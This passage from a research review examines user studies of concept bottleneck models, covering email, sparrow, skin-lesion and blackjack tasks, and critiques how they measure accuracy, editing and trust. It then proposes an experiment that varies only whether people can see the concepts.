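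Furby and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models and people rely on different concepts. Participants chose which features mattered but never had to say what colour a wing was, so the study doesn't show that people are bad at seeing concepts. The participants also weren't bird experts, who might choose differently.

The algorithm's choices are not necessarily better reasons either. It selects the features that make the model most certain of the species, and the model had learned its concepts from CUB's species-level labels. A score for nape colour may be useful because it carries information about the whole bird, which a person choosing features by their names could not know. Repeating the comparison with crowd workers' judgements of each photograph instead of the detector's scores would show how much of the gap comes from people's choices and how much from this leakage.

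## How people decide with a concept model's help

Two teams have had people make decisions with a model's help, which participants in those rating studies didn't have to do. Bogani and colleagues had 705 people sort emails or sparrows, and Furby and colleagues had 12 dermatology experts diagnose skin photographs and 104 other people play blackjack. Neither team found that a whole group with editable concepts decided significantly better than a group with simpler help from the model.

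### Two tasks and four kinds of help

In the studies by Bogani and colleagues, 363 people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, and 342 classified photographs as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Each person judged ten items with one of four kinds of help:

- no help;
- the model's label only;
- the label and six fixed concepts;
- the label and six editable concepts.

Each concept appeared as a box, blue if the model had detected it and grey if not. In the editable version, clicking a box switched the concept on or off, and the model updated its label. Concept scores ranged from −1 to 1. For example, clicking a concept scored −0.5 set its score to 1, and clicking it again restored the −0.5.

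Every participant received eight items that the model classified correctly and two that it got wrong, so anyone who always copied its label would have scored 80%. Nobody learned during the task which answers were right. The five most accurate people in each group received a £5 bonus.

The researchers deliberately chose tasks that differ in how familiar they are and how subjective their concepts are. Most people know what a suspicious email looks like, but whether it has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion. The two sparrows are unfamiliar to most people, but anyone can look for a striped chest. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed 74% of the time on the emails and 90% on the sparrows.

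### How much the help improved accuracy

The last column of the table covers only the sparrows that the model classified correctly.

| | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

On emails, all three groups with help did significantly better than the group without it, but these groups didn't differ significantly from one another. On sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without help. Neither did significantly better than the label-only group, so the result doesn't establish that the concepts helped people beyond what the label did.

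Participants could benefit from the model by accepting its label when it was right or rejecting it when it was wrong. Concepts are supposed to help people reject wrong labels, since a reader who spots a wrong concept has a reason to doubt the label. On emails that the model misclassified, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

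People got no such benefit with the sparrows, whose concepts were easier to check. Bogani and colleagues report that people with editable concepts were right on 60% of the sparrows that the model got wrong. The figures in the table imply about 70% for people without help, 55% for those with only the label and 50% for those with fixed concepts, each within about five points because of rounding. None of these differences was significant, but they suggest that the fixed concepts mostly made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong.

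People could usually have found evidence of the model's mistakes. The label predictor classified all 59 test sparrows correctly when given the true concept values, so a wrong label had to come from a wrong or weak concept score. Weak scores were harder to catch because the boxes showed only whether the model had detected a concept, not how strongly.

Uneven exclusions may have made the help look less useful than it was. The researchers excluded 38% of the people they recruited for the sparrow task, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the group without help and 9 were in the group with editable concepts. If the people who remained in the group without help were unusually careful, that group's 73% overstates how well people do alone. To fill the groups, the researchers also stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, though the results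 were the same when they analysed only those 400.

### A lesson along with the explanation

The groups that saw concepts also received more teaching. Everyone in the sparrow study saw three example photographs of each species. Before the task, the two concept groups also read a definition of each feature, saw where on the bird to look for it and learned which species it indicated. This teaching could have improved their answers even if the model had never displayed a concept value.

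The design can't separate the effect of the guide from the effect of the concept values, because no group received the guide alone. The same problem applies to the emails, where the concept groups learned that urgency indicates fraud and a request for a reply indicates a legitimate message. The guide may have been more useful for the sparrows, since most people presumably already had some idea of what fraud looks like.

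Two of the bird concepts also had names that didn't match what the detector had learned. To make the names easier to understand, the researchers changed CUB's "brown crown" to "crested head" and its "buff nape" (the back of the neck) to a warm-coloured eyebrow. A participant who looked for a crest was therefore checking a score that the detector had learned from labels for crown colour. The detector was also least reliable on these two concepts, and found only 30% of the brown crowns labelled in the 59 test photographs.

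### Which values people changed

People who could edit the concepts tended to change the values that the model had got wrong. The table shows the share of concept values they changed, split by whether the model's value matched the recorded one.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when the model's value was wrong | 22% | 33% |
| Changed when the model's value was right | 9% | 5% |
| Average number of changes over ten items | 6.9 | 9.6 |
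| People who never changed a value | 36% | 35% |

People distinguished wrong values from right ones better on the sparrows, but they still left two thirds of the wrong values unchanged, partly because about a third of the group never edited anything. Judging by the figures, even those who did edit changed only about half of the wrong values on sparrows and a third on emails. The instructions had asked people to adjust any feature they disagreed with, even if they accepted the label.

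The recorded values for the emails are open to doubt because language models produced them, guided by experts' labels for some of the emails. A participant who left a "wrong" value for "time pressure" unchanged may have read the email carefully and disagreed with the recorded value.

Editing was associated with better decisions only for the sparrows. People were right 88% of the time on sparrows for which they changed at least one value and 79% of the time on the others. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

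### Did editing help, or did careful people edit?

Bogani and colleagues make their strongest claim about the people who used the boxes. When they excluded participants who never edited, the editable group's accuracy on the sparrows rose from 83% to 86%, which was significantly better than the label-only group's 79%, though barely (p = 0.049). The same exclusion raised accuracy from 60% to 65% on the sparrows that the model misclassified.

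This comparison removes the least engaged people from one group but not the other. Some people in the label-only group would also have ignored the boxes if given them, but nobody can tell which. The editors may have done better because they looked more carefully at every photograph.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely to explain the whole result, because leaving out the non-editors did not improve results on emails by a comparable amount. Their supplementary results weaken this argument. The table compares the odds of a correct answer in the editable group with those in the group without help.

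| | Everyone in the editable group | Editors only | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1.65 | 2.04 | 24% |
| Sparrows | 1.98 | 2.69 | 36% |

The ratio rose in both tasks, about two thirds as much on emails as on sparrows. Editing an email's concepts wasn't associated with a better answer for that email, so the rise on emails probably reflects which people chose to edit. The same self-selection could account for much of the rise on sparrows.

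Comparing the same people's answers with and without edits gives better evidence that editing helped. Among the editors alone, the odds of a correct answer were still 2.9 times as high for sparrows with an edit as for those without, after adjusting for differences between people and between photographs. General carefulness can't explain this gap, because a careful person would be careful on both kinds of trial. But attention also varies from one photograph to the next. Someone who has just noticed a striped chest is more likely both to click the box and to name the bird correctly, even if clicking doesn't help.

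### Confidence and trust

Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 6. On sparrows, people with editable concepts were more confident (median 4) than people without help (median 3). No other difference between groups was significant in either task.

After the task, everyone who had used the model rated eight statements about trusting it. Neither the average rating nor the rating of any single statement differed significantly between the groups. When Bogani and colleagues left out the non-editors, ratings of one statement, that the system could do better than a novice, did differ in both tasks. On a seven-point scale, the editors' median was 3.5 on emails, compared with 4 in the label-only group, and 4 on sparrows, compared with 5. Correcting a model's mistakes may have lowered people's opinion of it, or people with a low opinion of it may have been more inclined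 to correct it.

Bogani and colleagues looked at sparrows for which the model's label was right but up to two of its concepts were wrong. Each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds that a person answered correctly by 0.72 in the group with fixed concepts and by 1.21 in the group that could edit them. The two figures differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from 1, which would mean no effect. If the pattern is real, seeing a wrong concept can make people doubt a correct label, and letting them correct the concept may prevent that.

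### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Furby and colleagues had earlier run two smaller studies. In the first, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten photographs showed malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The study's CBM had 22 clinical concepts selected by dermatologists, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified 70% of these photographs correctly. All 12 participants could edit the concepts, and half of them also saw heatmaps of the image regions behind each score.

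In the second, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack, the first without a model. The researchers trained one model on ordinary cards and a second on packs with unusual aces and sevens, so that the second would make more mistakes on ordinary cards. The first model recommended the best move for 98.9% of test hands and the second for 81.3%. Each model had four groups of 13 people. One group saw only the recommended move, one also saw concepts, one could also edit the concepts, and one could edit them and saw heatmaps.

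People edited concepts by moving sliders between 0 and 1. Furby and colleagues counted an edit as an error correction if the person changed the concept only once for that item and moved its slider to within 0.1 of 0 or 1. They treated all other edits as adjustments, which people make when they are unsure about a concept or want to see how it affects the label.

| | Edits | Error corrections | Edits that changed the model's label |
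|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology experts | 93 | 48 | 14 |
| Players, accurate model | 55 | 11 | 8 |
| Players, accurate model with heatmaps | 29 | 0 | 5 |
| Players, less accurate model | 73 | 47 | 8 |
| Players, less accurate model with heatmaps | 86 | 25 | 8 |

Seven of the 12 experts and 23 of the 52 players who had sliders used them. Players made more corrections when the model made more mistakes. Most edits left the model's label unchanged. People also made fewer edits as the studies went on, except to concepts that the blackjack model had got wrong, where edits stayed at about two per hand. People seem to have explored the model first and later edited mainly where they saw a reason to.

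### More accurate concepts, but not better decisions

The edits usually brought the concept values closer to the truth, but the model's own labels improved only with the less accurate blackjack model. In the skin study and with the accurate blackjack model, the labels got worse or did not improve. Simulations had shown that correct edits can lower accuracy in some models, but here people made the edits.

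Furby and colleagues suspect that people and the model rely on different concepts. Some of the edits may also have been experiments that people didn't undo before deciding for themselves. A slider left at 0.4 after a "what if" question counts against the model's label even if the person ignored that label.

Experts who made edits were right on 78.6% of the photographs, about the same as the 78.0% for those who didn't. Experts with heatmaps scored 81.7%, compared with 75.0% for those without, but each group had only six people, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

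The blackjack results were mixed. The table gives the share of best moves, leaving out the groups with heatmaps.

| | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Fixed concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, never edited | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts, edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Fixed concepts improved play significantly, but only by a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in just one direction. Players who edited did no better with the accurate model and 8.6 points better with the less accurate one, but their advantage across both models wasn't significant. The paper reports overall figures of 83.3% for players who edited and 84.7% for those who didn't. These labels are probably swapped, since the text describes a trend in the editors' favour and the subgroup averages also fit a higher score for editors.

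### When agreement looks like trust

Furby and colleagues treated experts' agreement with the model as a sign of trust. The model was right on 70% of the study's photographs. The experts agreed with its label on 82% of the 88 photographs they left unedited, and with its original label on 66% of the 32 they edited. The researchers conclude that experts who didn't edit trusted the model too much and that editing brought trust closer to the model's real accuracy.

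Experts may have edited the concepts because they already disagreed with the model. An expert who thinks the model has misclassified a melanoma has a reason to open the sliders, while one who agrees with it has little reason to. Agreement would then be lower on edited photographs even if editing didn't influence anyone's decision. Experts can also reach the same conclusion as the model independently, so 82% agreement doesn't show that they were deferring to it.

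The blackjack players agreed with the model more often when they made edits (87%) than when they didn't (77%). The 87% counts a match with any move the model recommended, before or after the edits, so players who edited had more chances to agree. Counting only the model's final recommendation, agreement was 83%. A player who wants to stand can also move the sliders until the model recommends standing, and the measure then counts that match as trust in the model.

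Furby and colleagues describe the result as possible overtrust, because more agreement brought better play only with the less accurate model. But a model that recommends the best move for 98.9% of hands is hard to overtrust, and players who made the best move 84% of the time should have followed it more often. Misplaced trust was more likely in the recommendations that players had produced by editing, since a mistaken edit can carry the player's own error into the model's recommendation.

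Bogani and colleagues criticise the design of these studies on several points:

- Groups of 13 are too small to detect modest differences.
- Blackjack isn't a typical use for a CBM.
- Sliders make little sense for concepts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten, and could have added noise.
- The blackjack study had no group without help.
- The skin study had no group without help, with the label only or with fixed concepts, so nobody can tell which part of the system made a difference.

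The fourth point needs a qualification. Players chose the best move 74.4% of the time in their first game, which they all played without the model. This isn't a fair baseline, because they hadn't practiced yet.

### What these studies can say about visibility

Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs help most when people are unsure of the answer, the concepts are easy to identify and people use the controls. The second condition is not clear support for requiring visible concepts, because the two tasks differed in medium and familiarity as well as in how clear the concepts were. Any of these differences could explain why editing was associated with better answers only on the sparrow task.

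Familiarity alone can change how people judge a classifier. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) compared people's judgements of a classifier on familiar images and on images of Kannada, an Indian script they didn't know. They were less sure whether its answers were right on the Kannada images, and their ratings moved towards the middle of the scale. Participants in Bogani and colleagues' study likewise chose the highest confidence rating for 25% of their answers on emails but only 12% on sparrows, so they had more to gain from advice about the birds.

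The email concepts were also vague, which is a different problem from being invisible. A clearer definition could help people decide whether an email shows "time pressure", but it wouldn't help them check a photograph for "loud music", because the photograph lacks the evidence.

Every photograph in the sparrow task showed all six concepts, which made the task fair but meant it couldn't test how people decide when they can't see a concept. The other tasks also used concepts that people could check by looking, such as "plaque" on skin and the total of a hand of cards. The experts didn't have the patient's history, which a clinic would normally provide, but no concept on the list represented it.

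People had chosen the concepts in all four tasks, and the lists were short. In the sparrow study, all six concepts also distinguished the two species, whereas a machine-written list can contain hundreds of items irrelevant to the choice. These studies therefore show what people do with a list that someone has already cleaned up, and even then participants left most of the wrong values unchanged.

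### Studies that come close

No one seems to have published a study in which people make decisions with a machine-written concept list, or one that varies only whether people can see the concepts. Several papers on CBMs report tests of "human intervention" that involve no people. Cagliyan and colleagues used a program to add phrases, and *Measuring What Matters* had a language model correct concepts. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, a program raised the score of every concept that the labels recorded as present. Accuracy on CUB rose from 76.5% to 83.2%, although the edits made 9.9% of the previously correct predictions wrong. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), on cancer imaging, corrected concepts with the recorded answers and left tests with radiologists to future work.

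Some studies had people change a model. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), participants saw the ten concepts a model relied on most for a class and removed those that might mislead it on new images. According to Furby and colleagues, the participants' choices worked better than random removal and almost as well as automatic methods. But the participants were repairing the model as a whole, so they didn't need to know whether a concept was present in a particular photograph.

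Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look ...*, let people choose which parts of a bird a classifier should compare. These people were right 72.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for people who saw a fixed explanation. In one example, the classifier had correctly identified a rufous hummingbird, but a user's choice of parts changed the answer to Anna's hummingbird. Such a change makes people more likely to reject the original, correct answer. Interactive controls can therefore mislead people even when the parts they select are visible.

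People may also mark down a model for using an abstract label, even when the generalisation is sensible. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), 33 people rated a simulated AI that judged whether railway scenes were dangerous and explained each judgement with snippets from other images. For a scene of children playing football beside the tracks, a good general explanation might show children playing various games beside tracks. Participants rated such explanations lower than exact matches and about as low as ones that showed the wrong activity throughout. They were very sensitive to errors about where people stood in relation to the tracks. However, they only rated the AI and didn't use it to decide anything.

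Research on explanations in general gives better reason to expect visibility to matter. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves the decisions a person makes with an AI when it lets the person verify the AI's advice, and that some accurate explanations take too much effort to verify. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people judging routes suggested by an AI were less likely to accept a wrong one when the explanation highlighted where the route crossed a wall. Over-reliance on the AI fell as its mistakes became easier to see.

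Explanations that people can't easily check may mislead them. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), people's confidence in wrong predictions tended to rise with the amount of explanation. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), a study of 136 people identifying birds, varied whether the explanations were correct, but not whether people could see what the explanations described.

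### An experiment that varies only visibility

To isolate visibility, researchers could keep the images, labels and model the same and change only the names of the concepts. Still frames from videos of nightclubs and restaurants would make this possible, because the soundtrack provides true values for sounds that a frame can't show. Each visible concept would have a partner that people can only hear:

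| Visible name | Non-visual name |
|---|---|
| "a dancing crowd" | "loud music" |
| "plates of food" | "clinking cutlery" |
| "a singer on a stage" | "live singing" |

The researchers would keep only frames in which both concepts in a pair are present or both are absent. They could then label the same score "a dancing crowd" for one group and "loud music" for another. The weights, the mistakes and the effect of every edit would be the same for both groups. Beforehand, other people would rate how strongly each name suggests a nightclub or a restaurant, so that neither group's list of names gives better clues to the answer.

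A language model could write the candidate names, and the researchers would choose pairs from its list. They should first simulate corrections to check that true values improve the model's label.

The experiment needs groups that receive the guide to the features without the concept values, which the sparrow study lacked:

| Group | Guide to the features | Model's label | Editable concept values |
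|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No | No |
| 2 | None | Yes | No |
| 3 | Visible names | Yes | No |
| 4 | Non-visual names | Yes | No |
| 5 | Visible names | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Non-visual names | Yes | Yes |

If A₃ is the accuracy of group 3, and so on, the effect of visibility on the value of editable concepts is

(A₅ − A₃) − (A₆ − A₄).

Suppose groups 3 and 4 both score 80%, group 5 scores 86% and group 6 scores 81%. Editable concepts then add 6 points when people can see them and 1 point when they can't, so the effect of visibility is 5 points. With ten images per person, the experiment would need about 190 people in each of these four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, even if everyone were equally skilled. Since people's skill differs, it would need more people or more images per person. The groups in the study by Bogani and colleagues had 85 to 95 people each.

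One main outcome should be people's accuracy on the images that the model misclassifies. Two such images per person are too few to measure this well. The other should be how much more often people change wrong values than right ones. In the earlier studies, this gap was 28 percentage points for sparrows and 13 for emails. If people can't check non-visual concepts, the gap should be close to zero in group 6. If it is as large as in group 5, people can infer the sound from the scene well enough, and the case for banning such concepts is much weaker.

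That inference would sometimes fail, for example at a silent disco. Researchers could measure how often people then confirm a false concept by using a separate set of frames in which the sight and the sound disagree. A "can't tell" button next to "present" and "absent" would also help, because without it researchers can't distinguish a person who accepts the model's value from one who has no idea.

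To deal with self-selection, the researchers could require people in groups 5 and 6 to judge every concept on a random half of the images and leave editing optional on the rest. Comparing the two halves would show how editing affects people in general, including those who would otherwise never edit. The main analysis should keep everyone in their randomly assigned group.

The same approach would work for a visible feature that is out of view in a particular photograph. Participants would see the same sparrow from the front or from behind, with the same concept scores. Since a hidden chest also makes the bird harder to identify, a comparison group would need to judge both sets of photographs without the model's help. In the extreme case, people would see no photograph. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), people judged a vision-language model's answers without the image. They saw first the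 answer alone, then an explanation, and finally scores for qualities such as how faithfully the explanation described the image. A similar score next to each concept might help people decide which ones to doubt when they can't look for themselves.

Another group could see a box around the part of the photograph that each score is based on. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird identification app tended to prefer explanations that marked the relevant parts on their own photograph over plain lists of parts. A box would show people where to check for "a dancing crowd", but for "loud music" it could at best surround a loudspeaker. The experiment would show whether people took the loudspeaker as proof of loud music.

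Finally, someone would have to test a complete machine-written list, with its several hundred items and its oddities. One group would use a model built on the list as the language model wrote it, and another would use a model built on the list after people had removed everything a photograph can't show. Both groups would have to see the same small number of concepts for each decision. The two models would differ in more than the visibility of their concepts, so the test wouldn't isolate the effect of visibility. But a designer could learn from it whether cleaning the list is worth the work.
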